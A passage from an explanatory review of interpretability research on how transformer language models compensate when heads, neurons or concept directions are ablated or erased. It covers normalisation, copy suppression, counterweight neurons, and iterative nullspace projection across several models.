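In an extreme case, self-repair can undo all of the damage. Suppose a head's output points in exactly the same direction as the whole stream and makes up a tenth of its length. The correct token's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 1. Removing the head shortens the stream by a tenth, so S/S' = 10/9, and the self-repair is (1/9)(10 − 1) = 1. The logit is still 10, and the model's output is identical, because the head changed only the stream's length, and dividing by the length removes that change.

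Real heads point only partly along the stream, so the divisor changes much less, but a ratio slightly above 1 can still outweigh a small direct effect. Suppose S/S' = 1.02 and a head contributes 0.1 to a logit of 10. Removing the head lowers the logit to 9.9, and the repair adds 0.02 × 9.9 ≈ 0.2, which brings it to about 10.1. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, even on tokens where the head had been helpful.

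They also measured how often ablating another head in the same model shrinks the divisor. Among the tokens where that head had its largest direct effect, S/S' exceeded 1 for 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest this happens because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions, so removing one shortens the residual stream vector, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it by as much.

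How much of all self-repair this explains is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of about 30%, but they describe it in some places as a share of the repair and in others as a share of the head's direct effect. If a model repairs half of a head's direct effect, for example, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair. The calculation also used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and it set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. Without these adjustments, the averages were too extreme to interpret. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists and is not trivial.

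More recent estimates of normalisation's share are lower. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) removed the ten heads that contributed most to copying the right name in the name-completion task. The model repaired 0.97 logits of the damage, and normalisation supplied about 0.14 logits of that repair. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the normalisation divisors were held fixed. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined in four newer models to normalisation. The studies measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, but none of the later ones found normalisation to be the main cause.

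The final normalisation also has a limited effect on behaviour because, apart from a small constant that some models add, it multiplies every logit by the same factor. It can make the model more or less confident, but it cannot return a token to first place after another has overtaken it. It therefore cannot explain why a model still chooses the same answer after an edit.

### Neurons that subtract less

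Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero, the neuron no longer responds, and the logit falls by only 0.3x although the head's direct effect was x. The difference of 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's behaviour erasure and its weakening anti-erasure. This example is a partial form of the erasure case in McGrath and colleagues' toy model.

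The largest responses often came from a few neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens. In Pythia-160M, they found that on most tokens the most responsive neuron had been lowering the correct token's score before the ablation while its layer as a whole was raising it, a difference they would have missed by measuring only whole layers.

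Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across the four models they examined this way, about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change a little after an ablation, in directions that largely cancel. The most responsive neurons also differ from one prompt to another. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens, so a researcher could not prevent this kind of repair by disabling one fixed set of neurons. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive neuron had typically opposed the correct token before the ablation, so anti-erasure does not account for all of the neurons' response.

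### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models had a mechanism for repairing themselves. The results on normalisation made them doubt this, because the repair it produces is a by-product of arithmetic. They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which would make much of the other self-repair a by-product too. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final answer, and each layer reduces the error in it. Several heads in different layers can do the same job. An early head reads a signal that the job needs doing, does the job, and probably writes a signal that it is done. If a researcher removes that head, the first signal remains in the stream and a later head acts on it.

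Some evidence fits this account. Rushing and Nanda took the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied it by three and added it to the same head's input. The head's direct effect shrank, and it shrank further with a larger multiple, as one would expect if the output includes a signal that the task is already done. However, the direct effect of other heads increased. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also fit the account. In the intact model, they sometimes copy names on general text. When the researchers gave the backup heads the stream that the name mover heads normally read, the backup heads began to copy names in the name-completion task as well.

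The hypothesis does not seem to hold for everything a model does. Some computations, such as suppressing the repeated name in GPT-2 small, need particular heads in a particular order. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair the loss of previous-token heads and induction heads, perhaps because models need them for almost every text.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) complicates that last observation. It reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models never abolished the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The loss of this ability ranged from 3.6% to 63.7% and was smallest in GPT-2 Large (3.6%) and GPT-2 Medium (4.7%). Other heads can evidently continue the sequence in those two models, but they may already have been doing so before the removal. Five heads are also a smaller share of a larger model, so a small loss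 there is weak evidence that anything changed in response.

Layers in newer models also seem to correct each other in normal operation, when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average was about −0.2, so each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's output. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

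How much the next layer undoes depends on how much the earlier layer writes. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead, most often early in the network. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this reversal may have a separate cause.

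Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which can draw on more context, removes the wrong ones. For instance, a layer reading the "202" in "1,808,202" might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" before the next layer removes two of them. This resembles the iterative inference hypothesis, but they did not test it directly. The pattern develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it was visible by 21%. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not have it, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout may be the reason. If so, dropout discourages this kind of adjustment between layers, whereas Wang and colleagues had supposed that it encourages spare heads.

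### Repair inside an attention head

Both early studies looked for repair in what later components add to the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of repair within a single head. A head scores each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so if one weight falls, the others must rise.

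Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If a researcher removes the first score, the second position takes the whole weight and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If the researcher removes both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0. Testing the first two scores one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

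Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and the dataset. In those cases, removing the two largest scores together generally did more damage than expected from their separate effects. The counts depend on cutoffs the researchers chose, and they don't measure what share of all self-repair arises this way. The results do show that a head can draw similar information from more than one position, so deleting a concept at one position may leave it available to the same head at another.

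### Larger models repair less of the damage in one task

The two early studies used models from 2023 or earlier with at most about 7 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues tested whether repair changes with size in six Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. The task was again name completion. Because ten heads may matter more in one model than in another, they adjusted the ablation in each model until it removed a contribution of roughly 0.8 logits to the right name's lead. They then repeated the test while freezing the heads that had responded most, so that these could not compensate.

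| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Share repaired | Fall with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

A negative fall means the lead grew. The three smallest models repaired more than the whole loss, while the two largest repaired about a third of it. Part of the difference comes from heads that push against the right name. These heads push harder in the smallest model than in the largest, so their opposition can shrink by more in the smallest.

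The larger models still have heads that compensate. Freezing them in the 12-billion-parameter model raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. But Gupta and colleagues found that the changes in all the attention heads outside the ablated and opposing groups added up to a recovery of only 0.07 logits. The main response in this model is spread over 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model, and other heads may be offsetting it. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

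The 6.9-billion-parameter model repaired only 32% here, although a model of about the same size restored 70% of the lost logit on factual prompts. The experiments differ in the model, task, parts removed and scoring method, so size alone does not determine how much a model repairs. The Pythia models are also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and the trend may not extend to them. If it does, unchanged behaviour after an important component is removed would be harder to attribute to self-repair in a large model than in a small one.

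### Scores and features

McGrath and colleagues measured the score of one token at the output. A layer can also write features that later layers use but that do not directly change any token's score. For example, an attention layer might add to the score of "baseball" and also record that the sentence is about an athlete. If that layer is ablated and another layer makes up the lost score, the measurements do not show whether the information about the athlete has come back too. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge the same limit in their work, which also concerns direct effects on the output.

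Simulated concept elimination depends on this distinction, because a concept such as truth can guide what a model does without making any one word more likely. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the concept has returned. McGrath and colleagues suggested that ablating several components at once might show whether the network replaces missing features, but left the question open.

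## The view that repair is the release of opposition already there

Some self-repair comes from later components that lower an answer's score in the intact model and lower it less after an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues saw in MLP layers. If most self-repair works this way, a model can withstand an ablation without backup components, because its later components respond to the ablation as they would to any other change in their inputs.

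### Copy suppression

The best-understood case is a single attention head in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. McDougall and colleagues found that this head corrects such mistakes. Here, it attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's score, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression.

Two tests on the model's weights support this description. When the head attends to a single token, that token is among the ten whose scores fall most for 84.70% of the vocabulary. When the head's input predicts a single token, the head attends most strongly to an earlier occurrence of that token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues also ran the model on ordinary web text and deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the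 model's predictions. The head therefore suppresses copying all the time, whether or not any part of the model is damaged.

The same head is one of the two negative name movers in the name-completion task. Without the name movers, these two heads have much less to suppress, which explains the 39% of the repair that McDougall and colleagues attribute to them.

The two heads also affect each other. Once the first has lowered a token's score, the second lowers it less, so if a researcher ablates the first, the second suppresses the token more. The second head has then taken over from the first, although it still responds to its input in the same way as before.

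Standing opposition also occurs in other tasks. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied rules that three Pythia models pick up from examples in the prompt. Some attention heads raise the score of the answer that fits the rule, and others, which Wang calls cancellers, lower it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In some cases the two effects nearly cancelled, so a group of heads with a small net effect may contain large opposing effects.

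### A true-or-false task in four models

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already there. They tested models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on judging whether statements are true or false. They paired each of about 1,200 true statements with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong verdict's. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

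One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models account for much of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. To measure the core's importance, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, so that the model processed a true statement with the core's activation for a false one. This reduced the margin by 52.7% in Llama and by up to 56.6% in the other models.

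They then looked for later units that respond to a change in the core. Using the weights alone, they chose units whose output strongly raises or lowers the likelihood of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Most of these units are single neurons, and the rest are mainly directions in the output of attention heads. The core can influence 81 of them.

### Ablation as a dose

A normal ablation experiment compares a component's intact state with one altered state. Two points are compatible with a sudden jump, a curve or a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues therefore set the core to a series of values, which they describe by a dose, λ. Let m be the midpoint between the core's activations on the two partner statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Setting the core to a value v then gives a dose of

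λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

For example, suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m = 2 and Δ = −2. Leaving the neuron at 3 gives a dose of +1. Setting it to 2 gives 0, and the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Setting it to 1 gives −1, which fully reverses its signal. Zero ablation gives −2, so a researcher who meant only to remove the signal would have inserted a signal for the wrong answer, twice as strong as the original.

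Other common ablations also give uneven doses. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 when the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for some pairs reached 5.1 in magnitude. Resample ablation from such a set leaves the signal roughly unchanged if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, and reverses it otherwise. Ahmad and colleagues propose that uneven doses account for much of the variation that led Rushing and Nanda to call self-repair noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They haven't reanalysed the earlier data to check.

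At each dose, they measured what a later unit contributes to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, whose core they had set to the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution, E, means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between doses of +1 and −1, they describe the contribution by a straight line:

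E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is its response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. A relay passes on the core's signal, so its support falls as that signal weakens.

### One counterweight at several doses

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model is a counterweight that opposes the verdict in the intact model. On true statements, its own contribution is −0.40 logits and its slope is also −0.40, so the line gives −0.80 at a dose of +1, −0.60 at +½, −0.40 at 0, and −0.20 at −½. The table compares the line with measured contributions, including some at doses beyond full reversal.

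| Dose on the core | Contribution given by the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

Removing the core's signal (from +1 to 0) therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40. In an ablation experiment this would look like repair, although the neuron still opposes the right verdict, just less strongly.

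The neuron needs no new function to support the right verdict at large negative doses. It still pushes against the core, which is now pushing strongly towards the wrong verdict. The response levels off at these doses and the line no longer fits, so Ahmad and colleagues apply the law only between +1 and −1, the core's natural values on the two statements.

### What a straight line rules out

McGrath and colleagues' toy model of self-repair contained a component that did nothing until its predecessor disappeared. If real components behaved like this, their contribution would stay level at first as the core's signal was reduced, then rise only once the signal was weak. A steady rise from the first reduction is evidence that the component was already responding to the core in the intact model.

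Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, a ratio that depends on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the units. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The 68 units respond to the core, but the cutoff did not test whether their responses were linear.

To test whether the response is linear, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variation at the new doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. However, both new doses lie between ones already used, so any smooth curve might have done well. A quadratic curve fitted better, with about a sixth of the line's squared error after adjusting for measurement noise. Its extra term barely changed the slopes,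 so a line is a good approximation but not exact. These results are evidence against a sudden switch, but they would also fit a response that grows gradually.

The model's weights provide separate evidence that the responses exist before any ablation. Each neuron's weights determine which directions of the residual stream it responds to. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely these weights match the direction in which the core writes, compared with 2,000 random units in the same layer. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

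The match predicts the order of the slopes, but not their size or sign. It predicts how much a unit matters in the intact model about as well, and that is hard to separate from the slope because the intact contribution is own + γ. The match still shows that the response depends on connections the model learned in training and is not simply a product of the intervention.

Two further results support this view. The strongest counterweights responded the same way in versions of the four models not yet trained to follow instructions. Many units also responded when Ahmad and colleagues disturbed the verdict differently, with a learned change applied throughout the network. Of 31 units they tested with the swap, with the learned change and with both together, 15 came to support the verdict on both true and false statements in all three tests.

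### The heads of the name-completion circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on components that other researchers had identified. They used GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, with the two name movers in layer 9 as the core, and varied the dose by swapping the two names. Of the ten heads in the circuit that come after the core, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head's slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Ahmad and colleagues list five of the other six heads as backups.

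Two of the three exceptions, both listed as backups, barely responded. The third was the other negative name mover, whose contribution fell and then rose. This third head gets much of its information about the core through the copy-suppression head. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the copy-suppression head along with the core, the third head's response became nearly straight.

The results for the heads with small slopes are less secure. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fit, two of the ten heads no longer passed the test, while a head in layer 8, which the core cannot influence, passed it.

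Backup heads, which copy "Mary", have the same kind of slope as a head that suppresses it. In McDougall and colleagues' account, a stronger signal from the name movers makes the suppressing heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend to it less. Either change lowers the later head's contribution to the answer, so both slopes are negative, although only the suppressing heads oppose the answer.

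### Released or recruited

A negative slope means that a unit contributes more when the core weakens, but the unit need not have been opposing the answer before. This weakens the claim that self-repair is nothing but release. For example, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an own contribution of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes only 0.002 in the intact model, and 0.095 towards the right verdict when the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues' definition makes it a counterweight, but it behaves as one would expect of a small spare part.

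A pure spare, meaning a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model, can even follow the law exactly. In the formula that Gong and colleagues used for a hidden backup, the answer's score contains the term [q + (1 − q)b]w, where q is 1 while the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. The backup b is 1 unless someone removes it, so removing it lowers the score by (1 − q)w. If q can also take values in between, plotting this drop against q gives a straight line with a negative slope. The backup's contribution then rises steadily from zero in the intact model to w once the main heads are gone, without switching on suddenly.

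The straight lines are therefore evidence against a component that switches on only after damage, but they are compatible with one that takes over gradually. Distinguishing release from takeover also requires the sign of the component's contribution in the intact model. By that test, release does occur and is sometimes large. The strongest counterweights in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral all oppose the right verdict in the intact model. In Gemma, reversing the core's signal changed one neuron's contribution on true statements from −1.42 to +0.47.

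The effects are much smaller in Llama, where the slopes of all 18 counterweights add up to only about 0.10. If their effects add, reversing the core would raise their combined contribution by about 0.2 logits on each statement, while the margin fell by about 2. Any repair in Llama must therefore come mostly from elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results do not rule out genuine switching, in which a component does not respond to small changes in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

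### How much of the repair is release

Gupta and colleagues measured the amounts directly in the name-completion task. They selected the heads that retrieve the right name, removed some of them, and divided the repair into three parts:

repair = release + backup response + normalisation.

Release is the reduction in opposition from the copy-suppression heads. The backup response is the net change across all other surviving heads and MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads produced 0.32 logits of release and 0.51 of backup response. The copy-suppression heads had been lowering the correct name's lead by only 0.41 logits, so removing ten heads released most of their opposition. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. Because opposition can be released only once, release cannot account for repair that keeps growing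 as more heads are removed.

The balance varies greatly between models. The next table divides up the repair in the six Pythia models after the researchers removed about 0.8 logits of support from each.

| Pythia model | Release | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Total repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 1B | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
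| 1.4B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 12B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Release accounts for two thirds of the repair in the smallest model and none in the next two, where other heads account for nearly all of it. Neither view fits all six models. The division is also imperfect, because Gupta and colleagues counted only two heads per model as copy-suppression heads. If another head opposed the right name and then opposed it less, that change appears in the table under "other attention heads".

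When Gupta and colleagues froze only the responding backup heads, the copy-suppression heads could still respond. Freezing the two copy-suppression heads as well raised the loss in the 410-million-parameter model from 0.08 logits to 0.73, which was almost all of the support removed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it raised the loss only from 0.88 to 1.02.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head provided most of the positive response, but freezing it caused a loss of only 0.10 logits. Freezing the copy-suppression heads too caused a further loss of 0.94, although they had released nothing when no component was frozen. This suggests that the two kinds of repair can replace each other. If so, a researcher who blocks only one of them could wrongly conclude that it is unimportant.

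### Cutting only the direct path

Gupta and colleagues also tracked the two responses in the 410-million-parameter model as they removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. The other components contributed more, while the opposition from the copy-suppression heads fell almost to zero by the tenth removal. Since both responses occurred together, the removals alone could not show whether they had the same cause.

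The researchers therefore tried a narrower edit in the Pythia models. They left the retrieval heads in place but subtracted those heads' output from the input of selected later heads only. The copy-suppression heads opposed the right name less, as they had after a full ablation. The backup heads did not contribute more, and in some cases contributed slightly less.

Copy suppression thus depends on a signal directly from the retrieval heads, while the backups seem to respond to wider changes that follow when those heads are missing everywhere. This is evidence for two mechanisms, but it does not refute Ahmad and colleagues, whose slopes include effects that travel through intermediate components. However, their weight-based measure of matching covers only the direct connection, so a researcher who relied on it could miss backups like those in the Pythia models.

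### Why normalisation plays a smaller part here

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to the final normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%. The difference comes largely from the kind of edit. Ablation tends to shrink the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced the core's signal with its opposite, and at large doses they added a stronger signal than the one they removed. The stream need not shrink under such an edit, and it grew on true statements in Gemma and Qwen.

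They calculated the limit from the change in the stream's size. If normalisation multiplies every contribution by g and nothing else changes, a unit that contributed E in the intact model will contribute gE, a change of (g − 1)E. For one Qwen neuron at the largest dose, E was −2.86 and g was 0.89, so normalisation could explain a change of (−0.11)(−2.86) ≈ 0.31, or 4.5% of the measured change of 6.94. This was the largest share among the three neurons they checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. At full reversal, the largest share was 0.6%.

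Normalisation also cannot turn opposition into support, because a negative number multiplied by a positive one stays negative. But the low figure applies only to this kind of swap. Ahmad and colleagues say that anyone who deletes a component should still control for normalisation, and the same applies to deleting a concept.

### When behaviour survives an edit that took hold

If the release view is right about a behaviour, the behaviour can survive deletion of a concept even though the concept has not come back. Suppose a model chooses an action when the action's score is above zero. A concept raises the score by 2.0, a later component that reads the same concept lowers it by 1.5, and unrelated inputs add 1.0, for a total of 1.5. An edit that removes the concept everywhere removes both the support and the opposition, leaving a score of 1.0, so the model still chooses the action.

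The edit removed the concept from every part of the model, and the action survived because the concept's net effect had been only 0.5. A researcher who knew only the concept's direct effect would expect a score of −0.5 and might wrongly conclude that a backup had restored the concept. In the takeover view, by contrast, the action's survival means that the same information may have reached the output by another route.

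No experiment described here demonstrates such a case. Ahmad and colleagues altered one or two neurons and left the model other information about whether the statement was true, and the remaining margin depended on that information. If the concept of truth were completely gone, released opposition could not keep the model's verdicts right on both true and false statements, because nothing in the model would distinguish them. The argument therefore applies only to behaviour that depends on more than the erased concept, as a goal might.

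Apart from the small test on names, their evidence also comes from one task and from the single position where the model gives its one-word verdict. They leave open whether the same account holds when a model writes longer text, and a goal that shapes a long series of actions is even further from what they tested.

A researcher could test for release by making the edit while holding the suspected counterweight at its output from the unedited model. In the example, this would lower the score from 1.0 to −0.5, and the drop would show how much the release had contributed. However, the frozen output was computed from the concept, so it puts some information about the concept back into the stream. If the model then behaves differently, the cause may be the missing release or the returned information.

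## The view that the usual edit leaves the concept in place

Both explanations so far assume that the model compensates for a loss, either because spare components take over or because opposing components push back less. A simpler possibility is that the edit did not remove the concept and later layers kept reading it. Much of what looks like rerouting would then be incomplete deletion. The main evidence comes from probes refitted at the edited layer, before any later component can respond.

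### Why one direction is often the wrong one

In Jiang's two-number example, a model stores a label twice as h = (y, y). Deleting the direction that the probe uses leaves the second copy for later layers to read, because it is the wrong direction to delete. If y is 1 or −1, the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) separate the two groups perfectly, so a probe may use either. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are still easy to tell apart, whereas projecting out (0.71, 0.71), the direction of the line that joins the two groups, leaves (0, 0) for both. In real activations, some dimensions are noisier than others, and a probe gains accuracy by relying less on the noisy ones. Its direction therefore usually differs from that of the line between the groups' averages, and deleting it leaves part of the difference between those averages.

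### Sixty models and a refitted probe

Jiang tested how often this happens in small sequence models, using three tasks that require an answer at every position. In the parity task, the model reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each symbol stands for one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the model outputs which of the six possible arrangements results. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

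Jiang used five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a network that carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each had four layers and represented each position with 128 numbers. Jiang trained each combination four times, for a total of 60 models.

After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 cases. The two exceptions were both Mamba models on parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy. A probe for a concept with more than two values has several directions, up to ten in the bracket task, and deleting all of them did not remove the concept either.

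Deleting one direction lowered the bracket transformers' accuracy by close to a third, but on parity and permutations it lowered every architecture's accuracy by only 0 to 4.9%. The concept was still readable in all of the models, so the drops show only how much each model relied on the deleted direction. They don't support the usual interpretation, which would be that the bracket transformers depend on the concept and the other models do not.

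A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the deleted direction carried almost none of the variation. Researchers often rescale every dimension to the same spread before they train a probe, then convert the probe's weights back to the original scale. Suppose the probe gives equal weight to two rescaled dimensions whose original spreads were 10 and 0.1. Converting back divides each weight by the spread, which gives 0.1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the dimension that barely varies. Jiang found a case like this in a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, fine-tuned on parity. The probe's direction carried no more of the variation than a random direction did, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%.

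The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. When Jiang fine-tuned the same Mamba model on brackets, the probe was most accurate (99.0%) in the last of the model's 24 layers. Deleting the direction there reduced performance by 0.67%, compared with 46% four layers earlier. A researcher who edits the layer where a concept is easiest to read may therefore choose one where the edit has little effect.

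### Iterative nullspace projection

If removing one direction is not enough, the obvious remedy is to remove more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues later applied to BERT.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project out the direction the probe uses. What remains lies in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it responds with zero.
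3. Train a new probe on what remains. Nothing is left along the first direction, so the new probe has to use one at right angles to it.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.
5. Combine the deleted directions into one subspace and project all of it out of the original activations.

In the two-number example, the first round turns (y, y) into (0, y), and the second turns that into (0, 0). Real concepts take more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from a set of word vectors in 35 rounds. This lowered a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a nonlinear probe still reached 85.0%.

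Jiang applied the procedure to the 60 models, with a limit of 100 directions, and deleted the resulting subspace while each model ran. As a control, Jiang deleted random subspaces of the same size. The relative drop is the accuracy lost divided by the model's original accuracy above chance, so a model that falls from 100% to 55% on parity has a relative drop of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The table gives averages over four runs. Chance for the probe is 0.5 on parity and about 0.17 on permutations.

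| Task | Model | Refitted probe after erasure | Relative drop | Drop with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
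| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Permutations | GRU | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

Deleting a single direction had caused a drop of at most 4.9% in these models, but deleting the subspace caused a relative drop of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations. Deleting random subspaces caused a drop of at most 0.039. The models therefore depended heavily on the directions that carried the concept, although the earlier result had suggested that they did not use it. The contrast may be smaller on parity, because an appendix to the same paper reports single-direction drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer and does not explain why they exceed 4.9%.

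The bracket task needs a different comparison because deleting a random subspace of 100 of the 128 directions did serious damage, with relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64. When Jiang deleted only 32 directions, the relative drop was 0.83 for the transformer and 0.56 and 0.67 for the two Mamba versions, compared with less than 0.04 for random directions. The results for the recurrent networks are less clear, since deleting random directions caused drops of 0.14 and 0.28.

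### What the large drops establish

Most of these erasures were incomplete. Only three of the ten combinations in the table reached chance within the limit in every run: the two Mamba versions on parity, and Mamba-2 on permutations. The LSTM lost almost all of its ability on parity while a refitted probe could still read the answer with 86% accuracy. This drop shows that the model needs the deleted directions, which is also how Jiang states the claim when discussing its limits. By the standard Jiang applies to single directions, it does not show that the model needs the concept, since much of the concept was still there. Mamba-2 provides the best evidence that a model needs the concept itself, because its probe accuracy fell almost to chance and its task accuracy fell too.

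Some of the damage may also be unrelated to the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the line between the averages of two groups, hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the rest of the space less. That line is the (0.71, 0.71) direction in the two-number example. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated Elazar and colleagues' experiments on BERT with this projection and with LEACE, a closed-form method. All three methods greatly reduced the information a probe could recover, but the iterative one changed the model much more than the other two.

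Jiang's random subspaces control for how many directions are removed, but not for which ones. A random subspace removes only part of any given direction, while the iterative method removes whole directions chosen because they correlate with the concept. Some of these may also carry other information that the model needs.

One training run had the opposite result. In one of the Mamba models on parity, the procedure finished after 23 directions and left a fresh probe at 0.514, but the model's accuracy did not fall. Jiang found no other completed erasure that left accuracy intact. Parity is the answer the model has to give, so if its answers were still right, the information must have survived somewhere. The edited layer was the last of the four, so the information most likely survived in that layer, in a form that linear probes cannot read. The final normalisation is nonlinear and might make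 such information usable, but the evidence comes from a single run.

### Larger models hold more copies

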